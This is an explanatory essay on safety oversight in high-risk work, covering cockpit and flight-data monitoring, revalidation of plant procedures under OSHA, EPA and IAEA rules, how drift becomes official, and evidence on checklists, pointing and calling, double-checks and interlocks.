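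The NTSB had suggested that the Bedford crew might not be unusual. Partial checks were common elsewhere, but the Bedford pilots made no valid check before 90 percent of their takeoffs, compared with 2 percent in the study. The 2 percent average could mean that many crews occasionally forget, or that about eight of the 379 aircraft are flown the way the Bedford crew flew. Reminders might help in the first case, but in the second someone would have to find those crews. NBAA published monthly totals rather than results for each aircraft, so its figures cannot distinguish the two. Flying magazine pointed out that anonymity persuaded operators to take part but also left the reasons for the omissions unknown.

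The study also shows that publicity about the accident, in which seven people died after the crew skipped this check, had little lasting effect on business pilots. Flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.80 percent before the accident to 1.47 percent after it, but were back at about 2 percent by the end of 2015. The overall rate of noncompliance was 17.66 percent up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015, more than a year after the accident, and 17.58 percent in the three months after the report.

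### How many observations are enough

Suppose that crews perform a step 95 percent of the time, and an airline wants to know if that rate falls. It observes 50 occasions and raises an alarm if it sees six or more omissions. If nothing has changed, the chance of exactly k omissions is

C(50, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(50−k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of 50. Adding up the chances for six or more gives about 4 percent, which is the risk of a false alarm. If the rate has really fallen to 85 percent, the same sum with 0.15 and 0.85 gives about 78 percent. The airline would therefore miss a tripling of omissions about one time in five.

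| Occasions observed | Omissions that raise an alarm | False alarm | Catches a fall to 90% | Catches a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% | Over 99% |

A larger sample mainly helps the airline notice smaller changes. With 50 observations, the airline will usually miss a fall from 95 to 90 percent, even though omissions have doubled. With 200, it will usually detect the fall, but each flight takes three to four hours to write up, so the reports alone would take 600 to 800 hours. If a step changes a sensor reading, software can check for it in thousands of recorded flights with little extra work.

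These percentages assume that the occasions are independent and that observation does not change behavior. An airline learns much less from observing 50 flights by five crews than one flight each by 50 crews, because one crew's flights tend to be similar. ICAO therefore counts a crew observed on two flights as one crew. If crews' compliance has fallen to 85 percent but rises to 92 percent under observation, an airline using a sample of 50 will detect the fall only about 21 percent of the time.

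Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. An airline that takes a new sample of 50 every month has about a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. The airline should therefore respond to an alarm by taking a larger sample before it introduces a new procedure or reprimands anyone.

### How monitoring fails

ICAO warned that if managers used audit data to punish a pilot even once, pilots at that airline would probably never accept the audits again. It reported that this had not happened in more than 6,000 observations by the Texas group. Early signs of lost trust are that more pilots refuse to be observed and that observed flights show far fewer problems than the recorder data.

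Complete anonymity protects pilots, but it also protects a crew that never performs a critical check. One compromise is to let one trusted person, often from the pilots' union, identify a crew from the recorder data and talk to them privately. This cannot work in a company with two pilots, where everyone knows whose data they are reading and the chief pilot may be one of the two. Such a company needs an outsider to read the data, which is a good reason for small operators to join a shared program.

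An indicator can also lose its meaning once it becomes a target. A pilot who knows that the software checks for full movement of the controls can sweep them around without looking at the result. Managers can improve the figures by loosening a limit. The airline in ICAO's example widened its definition of an acceptable approach between audits. This could have improved the figures even if the flying had not changed, but the airline judged the second audit by stricter criteria than the first. When a limit has to change, analysts should report the results under both definitions for a while. It also helps if the figures do not reflect the performance of the people who set the limits.

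Observation programs probably fail most often because nobody has to act on the findings. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department ran a program by itself and produced valid data, but the flight operations and training departments felt threatened and were not receptive. A few years later the airline ran a successful audit under a committee that included those departments and the pilots' union, so the people who would have to make the changes helped decide what to look for.

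Regulators do not necessarily check whether an airline fixes the problems its audits find. Under the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), which the agency still lists as active guidance, a US airline can run an audit without FAA approval or monitoring and need not share the results. This probably encourages airlines to look for problems, but outsiders cannot tell whether they fixed what they found. Each target for improvement should therefore have a named owner, a deadline and a date for measuring again, and someone senior to the owner should have to sign any decision to leave the problem alone.

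### Whether monitoring reduces accidents

No controlled study appears to have shown that cockpit observation or flight-data monitoring reduces accidents. The results from ICAO and from Klinect and colleagues concern errors and unstable approaches. Airline accidents, like shuttle losses, are too rare for one company to detect whether either method reduces them, and comparing airlines would be misleading if safer airlines adopted monitoring first.

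There is indirect evidence that the behavior these methods measure contributes to accidents. In an earlier study of major accidents involving crew error between 1978 and 1990, the NTSB found that crews' failure to start a checklist or perform it properly had helped cause six of the ten takeoff accidents. But the study examined only accidents, and crews also deviate from procedures on a large share of flights that land safely. Most deviations do no harm, so reducing them may not reduce accidents by the same proportion.

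Airlines could get better evidence by introducing monitoring to their fleets in random order, some a year or two before others, and comparing the fleets' recorded approaches and control checks. Recorders would have to run in every fleet from the start, and analysts would have to withhold the results from fleets still waiting for monitoring. The trial would still not measure accidents, but it could show whether monitoring changes how crews fly.

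## Revalidating procedures against actual practice

When observers find that people skip a step, the organization has to decide whether to change the practice or the procedure. It decides this through revalidation, a scheduled test of whether a procedure is still correct and still followed. The test often leads to re-baselining, or resetting the official procedure or limit, either by restoring practice to the old standard or by justifying a new one.

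### The US process safety rule

The most detailed US duties of this kind concern process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases in plants. They date from *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The rule (29 CFR 1910.119) applies to processes that hold at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, or 10,000 pounds of most flammable liquids and gases.

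OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) requires written procedures for every phase of operation that state the operating limits and the consequences of exceeding them. The plant must review these procedures as often as necessary to keep them in line with current practice, and certify every year that they are current and accurate. At least every three years, it must audit whether its procedures and practices are adequate and whether people follow them. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the process hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong and which safeguards would prevent it. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one member must know the process from experience.

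Between these reviews, the plant relies on management of change, a formal assessment required before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except a replacement that meets the original specification. The assessment covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, the procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorize it. Affected workers must be trained before the process restarts.

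Management of change works only if somebody proposes the change, and drift usually happens without a proposal. For example, an operator who gets used to leaving a pump unattended does not request a change first. The scheduled reviews therefore have to catch what management of change misses. However, the rule requires only one person on the audit who knows the process, and that person may work for the manager whose unit is under audit. The rule also requires the plant to keep its hazard analyses for the life of the process but only its two latest audit reports, so an auditor may find no record of how people worked ten years earlier.

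### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OSHA's intervals stayed the same. The agency had been revising the rule, but in September 2025 it moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The project was still on that list in 2026, which means OSHA expected to take no step for at least 12 months, as the law firm Orr & Reno explains.

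The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel program to protect the public and the environment around such plants. Its rules require the same annual certification, according to the text on CustomsMobile. In 2024 EPA added several duties, including third-party audits in some circumstances, with a compliance date of May 10, 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) then proposed to withdraw or narrow many of them. The agency proposed either dropping the audits or requiring them only at facilities with two or more reportable accidents in five years, a requirement that would lapse after ten years, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026).

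EPA expects the whole proposal to save about $235 million to $240 million a year. The audits account for only $1.9 million to $7.5 million of those savings, although they are the part that would bring in reviewers from outside the company. The 2026 regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website still listed the change as a proposal.

### The ten-year review of nuclear plants

Many countries require a broader and slower exercise for nuclear plants, called a periodic safety review. The operator reassesses the whole plant, typically every ten years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's current guide, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). A revision of the guide has reached the member-state comment stage, and *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)*, a status list from the German nuclear safety organization GRS, does not yet show it as published.

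The IAEA's draft *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* keeps the ten-year interval between reviews because, within a decade, safety standards and analytical methods are likely to change, equipment ages, experienced staff leave, and many small modifications may together reduce safety. With a longer interval, the operator could find important problems too late and lose the people who remember the previous review. Each review should take no more than three years.

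The operator and the regulator agree on the scope and the applicable standards before the review starts, which makes it harder to choose a lenient standard once the findings are known. Reviewers then examine 14 subjects, including ageing equipment, emergency planning and operating procedures. The procedures have to match the actual plant and current practice. Reviewers concentrate on the procedures that matter most for safety and may sample the rest. They record a deviation when practice falls short of current standards or the plant's license, or contradicts the plant's own documents. A final assessment considers the findings together.

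The operator remains responsible for the review, so it judges its own staff. The IAEA acknowledges this difficulty and suggests external consultants for parts of the work on human performance. According to an IAEA brochure, the agency also offers countries an outside check of their review programs. Some countries, including the United States, use continuing assessments instead of periodic reviews. The draft accepts these assessments if they are as thorough, and notes that they avoid a large backlog of corrections every ten years.

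| Duty | Interval | What reviewers compare | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of procedures | 1 year | Written procedures and current practice | The plant can certify without a fresh review |
| Compliance audit | 3 years | The plant's practices and the rule | The auditor may come from the same unit |
| Hazard analysis revalidation | 5 years | The old analysis and the current process | The team may take a drifted process as given |
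| Management of change | Before each change | The proposed change and its effect on safety | Changes that nobody proposes escape it |
| Periodic safety review | About 10 years | The plant, its documents and current standards | Drift can last for years between reviews |

### How to revalidate a procedure

None of these rules prescribes how to compare a written procedure with the work. A sound method starts with an operator performing the task while an engineer who understands the hazard and someone from another unit watch. Asking the operator to describe the task is a poor substitute, because people tend to describe the official version. The team should observe every shift, and managers should promise not to punish anyone for what the team finds, as airlines do with findings from cockpit observers.

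The team writes down each difference from the procedure, including steps that operators have added, and asks when and why it began. The team should wait until afterwards to sort the differences, because operators will become defensive if someone judges them as they work.

For each difference, the team then works out what the written step prevents and whether the actual practice still prevents it. The practice is a better way if it protects at least as well and has some further advantage, a harmless variant if it leaves the protection unchanged, and an eroded safeguard if it weakens the protection, even if nothing has gone wrong. If nobody remembers what a step is for, the team should treat its omission as an eroded safeguard until someone finds out.

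If workers have found a better way to do the task, the team adds it to the procedure through management of change. If their variant is harmless, the team can loosen the wording, because people learn to ignore a procedure that forbids harmless things. If a safeguard has eroded, the team either restores the old practice or justifies a new standard that protects at least as well. Restoring the practice usually means fixing whatever made people abandon it, such as a missing tool or too little time.

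Someone outside the management chain responsible for production should approve the revised procedure. OSHA's rule requires an authorization for each change but lets the plant decide who gives it. Supervisors then train everyone who does the job and explain the reason for each step. The team observes the work again after about a month and after six months, because compliance right after training is weak evidence that it will last.

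### Unloading a solvent truck

Suppose a chemical plant receives about three truckloads of flammable solvent a week. Each holds 20,000 liters, and the pump moves 500 liters a minute. The written procedure has ten steps:

1. Check the delivery papers against the label on the storage tank.
2. Chock the truck's wheels.
3. Read the tank gauge and confirm that the load will fit.
4. Connect the grounding cable.
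5. Connect the hose.
6. Test the hose for leaks with nitrogen.
7. Open the valves on the tank and the truck.
8. Start the pump and stay beside the emergency stop.
9. Stop the pump and close both valves.
10. Drain and disconnect the hose, then remove the cable.

The team watches deliveries on all three shifts and finds three differences.

| Difference | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Operators read the gauge again halfway through, because it has stuck twice | Better way | Add the second reading |
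| Operators chock the wheels before checking the papers | Harmless variant | Allow either order before step 3 |
| On two shifts, the operator leaves the pump and returns every 15 minutes | Eroded safeguard | Restore attendance or replace it |

The last habit began four years ago, when the plant cut the unloading crew from two people to one. The unit manager proposes to rewrite step 8 as "check the pump every 15 minutes" and points to about 600 deliveries since then without a spill.

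The approving engineer, who does not report to him, looks up the hazard analysis, which assumed that someone would stop the pump within 30 seconds of a hose failure, after 250 liters had spilled. An operator who is away for 15 minutes could return to a spill of 7,500 liters, and the basin around the truck holds 3,000. The clean record does not reassure her either, because 600 deliveries without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 200 (the 95 percent upper confidence limit), or about one failure every 15 months.

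She refuses the new wording but agrees to a device that stops the pump and closes both valves when the hose loses pressure, if a water test shows that it works within 30 seconds. Installation will take three months. Until then, a worker from the next unit stands by the emergency stop. He lacks the site's full unloading qualification, so she grants a 90-day waiver. When it expires, unloading has to stop unless the device has passed its test.

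The device passes, but the team returns six months later and finds that one shift has bypassed it because it keeps tripping for no reason. The safeguard has eroded since the last check, and the remedy is to fix the false trips.

### How re-baselining can ratify drift

Re-baselining can be worse than ordinary drift, because it can turn an informal departure into the official standard. If each review starts from the practice that the last one approved, reviewers see only the latest small change. NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage grew in this way. Under the unit manager's proposal, the departure from step 8 would have become the standard, and the next review would have found the crew following its procedure perfectly.

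OSHA's wording allows this. Plants must review procedures to make sure that they "reflect current operating practice", and revalidate the hazard analysis so that it is consistent with the current process. Read literally, both duties require the plant to update its documents to match the work. The rule does constrain these updates, since procedures must also agree with the recorded safety information, including safe limits for temperature and pressure. But that information can change too, because the plant must update it when an approved change affects it and may reconstruct it if the original is lost.

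The most direct protection is to compare practice with the original design basis, the assumptions under which the designers judged the plant safe. In the example, the hazard analysis exposed the problem at once. *PSR Safety Factors*, a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), calls for nuclear reviewers to confirm that these assumptions still hold and will hold until the next review. But the original design basis can itself be wrong. Comparing the plant with current standards as well, as the IAEA recommends, can reveal that the design was never safe enough.

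Reviewers should also check the combined effect of past changes. Suppose a relief valve has 20 percent spare capacity, and six successive changes each raise the load on it by 4 percent. Each change looks minor, but together they raise the load by about 27 percent (1.04^6), which is more than the valve can handle. Management-of-change reviews cover one proposal at a time, so every new request should state the cumulative change.

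Waivers should expire, so that the original requirement returns unless someone makes a new case for an exception. Expiry would have forced NASA to re-examine the shuttle waivers that it left unreviewed for a decade. Expiry alone is weak because people can renew waivers routinely, as NASA's booster manager did with the O-ring launch constraint. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence and a more senior signature, and the form should show how many renewals came before. OSHA's rule is a starting point because it makes plants consider how long a change needs to last.

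Whoever wants the new standard should have to supply positive evidence that it is safe, such as a test or a calculation. A period without accidents should not be enough. This takes time and will sometimes block a harmless change, but it prevents people from approving a departure from the procedure just because data is lacking.

These protections make ratified drift easier to see, but a determined manager with a weak approver can still get past them. Never updating procedures to match practice would be worse, because some old procedures are inferior to current practice, and operators at a plant that keeps them learn not to take the written rules seriously.

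### Certification on paper

In a letter to a consultant, OSHA (1994) confirmed that an employer may certify its procedures every year without reviewing them every year. The employer must have an effective system for managing change, add the resulting modifications to the procedures and determine that no other changes have occurred. This is a reasonable reading of the rule, which requires an annual certificate but no annual review. But a plant can hardly know that no other changes have occurred unless someone checks how the work is done.

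Accident investigators have found false assurance of this kind. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers had certified an outdated start-up procedure as current before the explosion that killed 15 people in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found a related failure at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, where a heat exchanger burst in June 2013 and two workers died. In 2001 the company had added valves that could cut its two exchangers off from their pressure relief. A hazard analysis revalidation in 2006 recommended locking valves open to keep both exchangers protected, and the company recorded the recommendation as complete. But nobody had locked the valve on the spare exchanger, which was the one that burst. Inspecting the equipment would have revealed the unlocked valve.

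Inspections provide similar evidence. When OSHA inspected refineries under a national program that began in 2007, operating procedures, hazard analysis and management of change were among the parts of its process safety management rule that it cited most often. Citations and accidents don't show how often companies certify procedures without checking them, because inspectors record violations and investigators come only after something has gone wrong.

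A plant can check for itself whether managers are certifying procedures without comparing them to actual work. Warning signs include one manager certifying dozens of procedures on the same day, years of certification that have changed no procedure, and operators carrying their own marked-up copies. Recording which task someone watched, and on what date, would make it harder to certify a procedure without checking it.

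### How often to review

Little measured evidence supports any of these intervals. The IAEA's case for ten years is a reasoned expert judgment. OSHA's one-, three- and five-year periods have applied to every covered plant since the 1990s, so there is no comparison group with different intervals.

Simple arithmetic does show what matters. If drift can begin at any time, reviews come every T years, and each has a chance p of noticing it, the average time before someone notices is

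T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Interval | Chance that a review notices | Average time undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 19.5 years |
| 1 year | 50% | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 50% | 4.5 years |
| 5 years | 90% | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 90% | 6.1 years |

A yearly sign-off in which reviewers almost never find anything is far worse than a thorough review every five years, or even every ten. The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of detecting drift. If the same team misses the same problem each time, the drift will last longer than calculated.

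Accident counts do little to settle the dispute over EPA's proposal. The agency wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that its standards reduce releases, and Holland & Knight report that it cites a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The fall is too large to be chance alone, but there is no comparison group. *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, replies that at least 70 facilities had more than one reportable accident between 2016 and 2020. If 500 accidents had occurred at random among 12,000 equally hazardous facilities, roughly the number in the program, only about ten facilities would have had more than one. Accidents therefore cluster at certain sites, perhaps because of poor management, or perhaps because large sites such as refineries have more equipment that can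 fail.

Companies could collect better evidence on how often to review procedures, at low cost. A firm with many similar units could randomly assign each one to a review every two years or every five, then have the same outside team walk through the same jobs in all of them and count the eroded safeguards. Even without a trial, recording when each difference between practice and procedure began would show how fast they diverge, and a plant could use that rate to set its review interval.

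## Building checks that are hard to perform emptily

People perform a check emptily when they complete and record it without examining what it covers. A plant manager, for example, can certify a procedure without watching anyone follow it, because signing takes the same effort either way. Most checks have this weakness to some degree. Designers cannot force anyone to pay attention, but they can make faking a check take nearly as much work as doing it, or require an answer that shows when someone has not looked.

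| Check | What it requires | How people perform it emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A mark on a form | They sign later, or sign many at once |
| Spoken confirmation | Saying aloud what state the item is in | They recite from habit |
| Challenge and response | One person reads each item, another verifies it and answers | They answer without looking |
| Independent double-check | A second person repeats the work without knowing the first result | They share the answer beforehand |
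| Interlock | Hardware or software stops the work until a condition is met | They bypass it |

The table lists the five checks from easiest to hardest to fake. This order is a judgment about design, since no study seems to have compared all five on the same task.

### Pointing and calling on Japanese railways

The most elaborate form of spoken confirmation comes from Japan's railways. According to Nishiue's *Pointing and Calling*, steam locomotive crews called out signals to each other more than a century ago and began pointing at them as well in the late 1920s. Japanese National Railways made the pointing compulsory in 1970.

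A guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare describes the full sequence. The worker looks at the object and points at it with an outstretched arm while saying its name. He then raises his hand to his ear and pauses to ask himself whether the object is really in the right state. If it is, he swings the hand down toward the object and says "yoshi" ("good"), which he also hears himself say. Many calls include a value. In an example from IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, a driver leaving Nagoya points at the timetable and reads out the departure time to the second.

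*Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) lists four reasons researchers have proposed for why pointing and calling might work. Pointing directs attention to the object. Eyes, ears, mouth and muscles all take part, so the check does not depend on one sense. Moving and speaking keep the worker alert. The gesture also puts a delay between seeing and acting, which prevents hasty responses.

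The experiment that made pointing and calling famous took place at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute in 1994. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, who describe it in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (1996), based it on a 1965 railway study in which people had to respond to one of five visual signals shown in random order. Before responding, participants called out, pointed, did both or did neither. They pressed the wrong button 2.38 percent of the time when they did neither, 1.00 percent when they called out, 0.75 percent when they pointed and 0.38 percent when they did both.

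Calling alone left 42 percent of the errors, and pointing alone left 32 percent. If the two worked independently, using both would leave about 13 percent (0.42 × 0.32). Using both left 16 percent, so each seems to prevent errors that the other does not. But the task was pressing one of five buttons, which is much simpler than driving a train, so the 84 percent reduction may not carry over to other tasks.

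Later laboratory tests had more mixed results. Haga (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 students as shapes appeared to the left or right of a screen. Those who pointed looked directly at the shape in 95.7 percent of trials, compared with 75.2 percent for those who did not. In the last trial, the shape had an unexpected gap. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed it, as did two of the ten who did not. Pointing therefore helps direct people's gaze, but they can still look directly at a fault without noticing it.

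In *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, another test with 20 people, Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) found that the method made people faster, but not more accurate, when the rule for answering kept changing. Errors were already rare (2.5 percent), which left little room for improvement. In a student thesis, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) found that the method still reduced errors under time pressure, although part of the task was a search that pointing may have made easier. Kajita's second experiment suggested that hurried participants paid little attention to the pointing, so even a check designed to hold attention can become an empty gesture.

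Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty is getting people to point and call at all. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, watched 70 tasks that required it on an Osaka construction site and saw nobody do it. Every worker surveyed there and at a site in Fukushima knew the method, and about 70 percent had been trained in it. They cited embarrassment less often than being in a hurry, the job being short or nobody around them doing it. Hamaguchi then had supervisors praise workers who pointed and correct those who did not, and he visited the Osaka site to coach them. About six weeks after the training, workers there pointed and called about 90 percent of the time. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when he watched from a nearby pavement, the rate was about 60 percent. The workers' own questionnaire answers showed no significant change, so the evidence for the rise comes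 from one site and one observer, who was also running the program.

New York's subway uses a simpler version that is harder to fake. Before opening the doors, the conductor must point at a striped board fixed to the platform. The board is opposite the conductor's window only when the train has stopped in the right place. According to *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things* (Richarz, 2017), the number of wrongly positioned trains fell 57 percent within two years. This is a before-and-after figure from the transit authority, with no comparison group.

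Shinohara and colleagues warn that workers who must point at many signals become rushed and tired, which can itself cause errors.

### Answering without looking in the cockpit

Pilots use challenge-response checklists, in which one pilot reads each item and the other verifies it and answers aloud. For many of these checklists, the pilots first set the switches from memory in a fixed pattern called a flow, then use the checklist to verify the result. This gives them a second chance to catch a switch they forgot.

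*Cockpit Checklists* (1993), by Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener, describes how crews used such checklists in practice. Some pilots read several items in one breath. Some skipped the flow and set each switch only as the checklist named it, which removed one of the two defences. Others lost their place after an interruption, or saw a wrongly set switch as correct because they expected it to be. The study was qualitative, so it did not measure how common these habits were.

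For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the manual, however minor. He recorded 899, or about 15 a flight: 194 in using checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot, and 314 in other procedures. Nearly half of the checklist deviations were skipped flows or answers given without looking. Both are easy to miss because the checklist sounds the same as when pilots do it properly.

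Crews caught and corrected only 18 percent of all deviations and 14 percent of those involving checklists. When captains were monitoring, they caught 28 percent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12 percent when they were monitoring. A challenge works less well when a junior pilot has to challenge a senior one, because the junior pilot may see the deviation but hesitate to mention it.

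One airline's checklists contained 197 items, each of which pilots could get wrong in several ways, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1 percent of opportunities. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent of deviations had no visible consequence. Berman observed the flights alone and judged whether pilots had looked by which way their heads were turned, so he could have counted too many deviations or too few.

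The wording of a checklist answer can make it easier to give the answer without really checking. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes an imagined captain who hears "Pressurization?", glances at the landing altitude selector and replies "Set". That answer would sound right whichever control he had looked at. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurization switched to manual. The crew missed the setting during preflight preparation and on two checklists, then lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

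Pilots forgot a critical task, and the checklist did not catch it, in five of the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that were attributed mainly to crew error (Dismukes and Berman, 2008, *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*). Nobody knows how many accidents checklists prevented over the same years. Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots answer checklist items by stating the actual setting, and touch the control as they do so. Many airlines revised their checklists in this way, but no trial seems to have measured the effect on accidents.

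### What surgical checklists achieved

Surgery has much better outcome data because complications are common enough to count. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that operating teams pause to go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms, for example, the patient's identity, the surgical site and the instrument count.

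*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. The death rate fell by almost half, from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. The individual steps alone can't easily explain so large a drop. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34 to 57 percent. If only these additional patients had benefited, their risk of death would have had to fall by about 3 percentage points (0.7 ÷ 0.225), but the average risk had been only 1.5 percent. Perhaps the checklist also improved teamwork or made people more careful. But hospitals that volunteer for a study may improve for other reasons, and this study had no comparison group.

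Ontario then asked all its hospitals to use checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. It found no significant change in deaths or complications. The result was compatible with a reduction of up to about 20 percent in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving Haynes and colleagues had reported.

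*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) has the strongest design of the three. This Norwegian study was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the checklist, but at a randomly assigned time. Complications fell sharply. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance. The trial covered five surgical specialties in two hospitals, too few for random timing to balance all their differences.

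Two later studies looked at longer periods. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared 14 South Carolina hospitals that had completed a program for introducing the checklist with 44 that had not. Deaths fell in the first group and rose slightly in the second, but the 14 hospitals had chosen to take part and to finish. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) found that surgical deaths fell faster while Scottish hospitals were introducing the checklist, though a national safety program ran at the same time.

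| Study | Comparison | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Eight hospitals, before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | 101 hospitals, before and after | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2015 | Five specialties, random timing | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% |
| Haynes and colleagues, 2017 | 14 hospitals with the program, 44 without | Not compared | 3.38% to 2.84% with, 3.50% to 3.71% without |

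A popular explanation for the Ontario result is that teams filled in the checklist without really using it. Ontario's hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but such records can be badly wrong. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100 percent compliance with the checks before incision. Teams completed an average of four of the 13 items, and no team completed them all. In *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room* (2015), Russ, Rout and colleagues observed teams in five English hospitals. The teams checked about two-thirds of the items, and in more than 70 percent of cases they did not stop and concentrate on them.

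Completing the whole checklist is also associated with better results. *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (van Klei, Hoff and colleagues, 2012) covered 25,513 patients at a Dutch hospital. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, and after adjustment for differences in health, the odds of death were 56 percent lower when the team completed the checklist but no lower when it completed only part. Teams with time to finish the checklist may also have been less rushed in other ways, so the checklist probably explains only some of the improvement.

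This makes empty use a plausible explanation for Ontario, but nobody observed enough operations there to confirm it. The patients were also at lower risk than those in the other studies, some hospitals may already have performed the checks informally, and three months is a short time to change how teams work. If the province had recorded how many items each team discussed, it could have tested whether hospitals whose teams discussed more of them had better results.

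### Double-checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In a primed check, the second nurse learns the first one's answer before checking, for instance when the first nurse holds out a syringe and asks "five milligrams, right?" In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription herself, and then the two compare results. Priming makes both nurses more likely to miss the same error, and any second reviewer adds less when their errors are correlated with the first reviewer's.

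Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, watched 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses performed a primed check on 3,296 of these doses and an independent one on 36. The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. Nurses may take a check more seriously when they choose it, or careful nurses may ask for more checks. With only 36 independent checks, the study could not show whether independence helps.

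*The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error* (Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment at the Railway Technical Research Institute that tested independence directly. Students searched 12 screens for 72 target characters scattered among lookalikes. Either one student searched twice or two students searched once each. On the second search, the screen either kept the first search's marks in red or removed them.

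Every kind of double-check left fewer misses than a single search. When one student searched twice, hiding the marks from the first search significantly reduced the misses, and the student did about as well as a pair. When the marks were visible, students rushed the second search. This suggests that an organization with only one person available can get much of the benefit of a second checker by hiding the first result. But the participants were students looking for characters on a screen, and the researchers do not know whether the visible marks made them lazy or merely drew their eyes away from unmarked targets.

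Independent checks take more work, which probably explains why nurses avoid them. Masuda and colleagues point out that staff must erase marks or use separate forms, then compare two sets of results, and can make mistakes in the comparison. Nurses already miss many required checks. Matsushita and Kobayashi, in *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, found that 27 nurses doing simulated injection work performed the necessary safety checks only 20 to 70 percent of the time, and less often when they had several tasks at once.

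Comparing labels is also a poor way to find a rare mismatch. In Mitobe's *An experimental study on the difficulty of error detection during drug identification*, people judging whether two drug names or doses matched were slower and made more errors when the pair differed. A nurse who asks "is this the same?" is therefore least reliable when there is an error to catch. If she writes down the dose before seeing the label, she has something independent to compare the label with.

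### Interlocks and the cost of bypassing them

An interlock is a forcing function built into hardware or software, such as a guard that must be closed before a machine will start. It does not depend on anyone paying attention, but it protects only against the conditions its designers chose, and only if it works. Nobody had tested the interlock between the gust lock and the throttles on the Gulfstream jet that crashed at Bedford.

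Hospital bar-code systems come close to an interlock. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software warns the nurse if they do not match the prescription. Poon, Keohane and colleagues observed 14,041 doses at a US hospital as it introduced the system ward by ward (*Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, 2010). Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors on 11.5 percent of doses without the system and 6.8 percent with it. This is better evidence than exists for required double-checks, though the study was not randomized.

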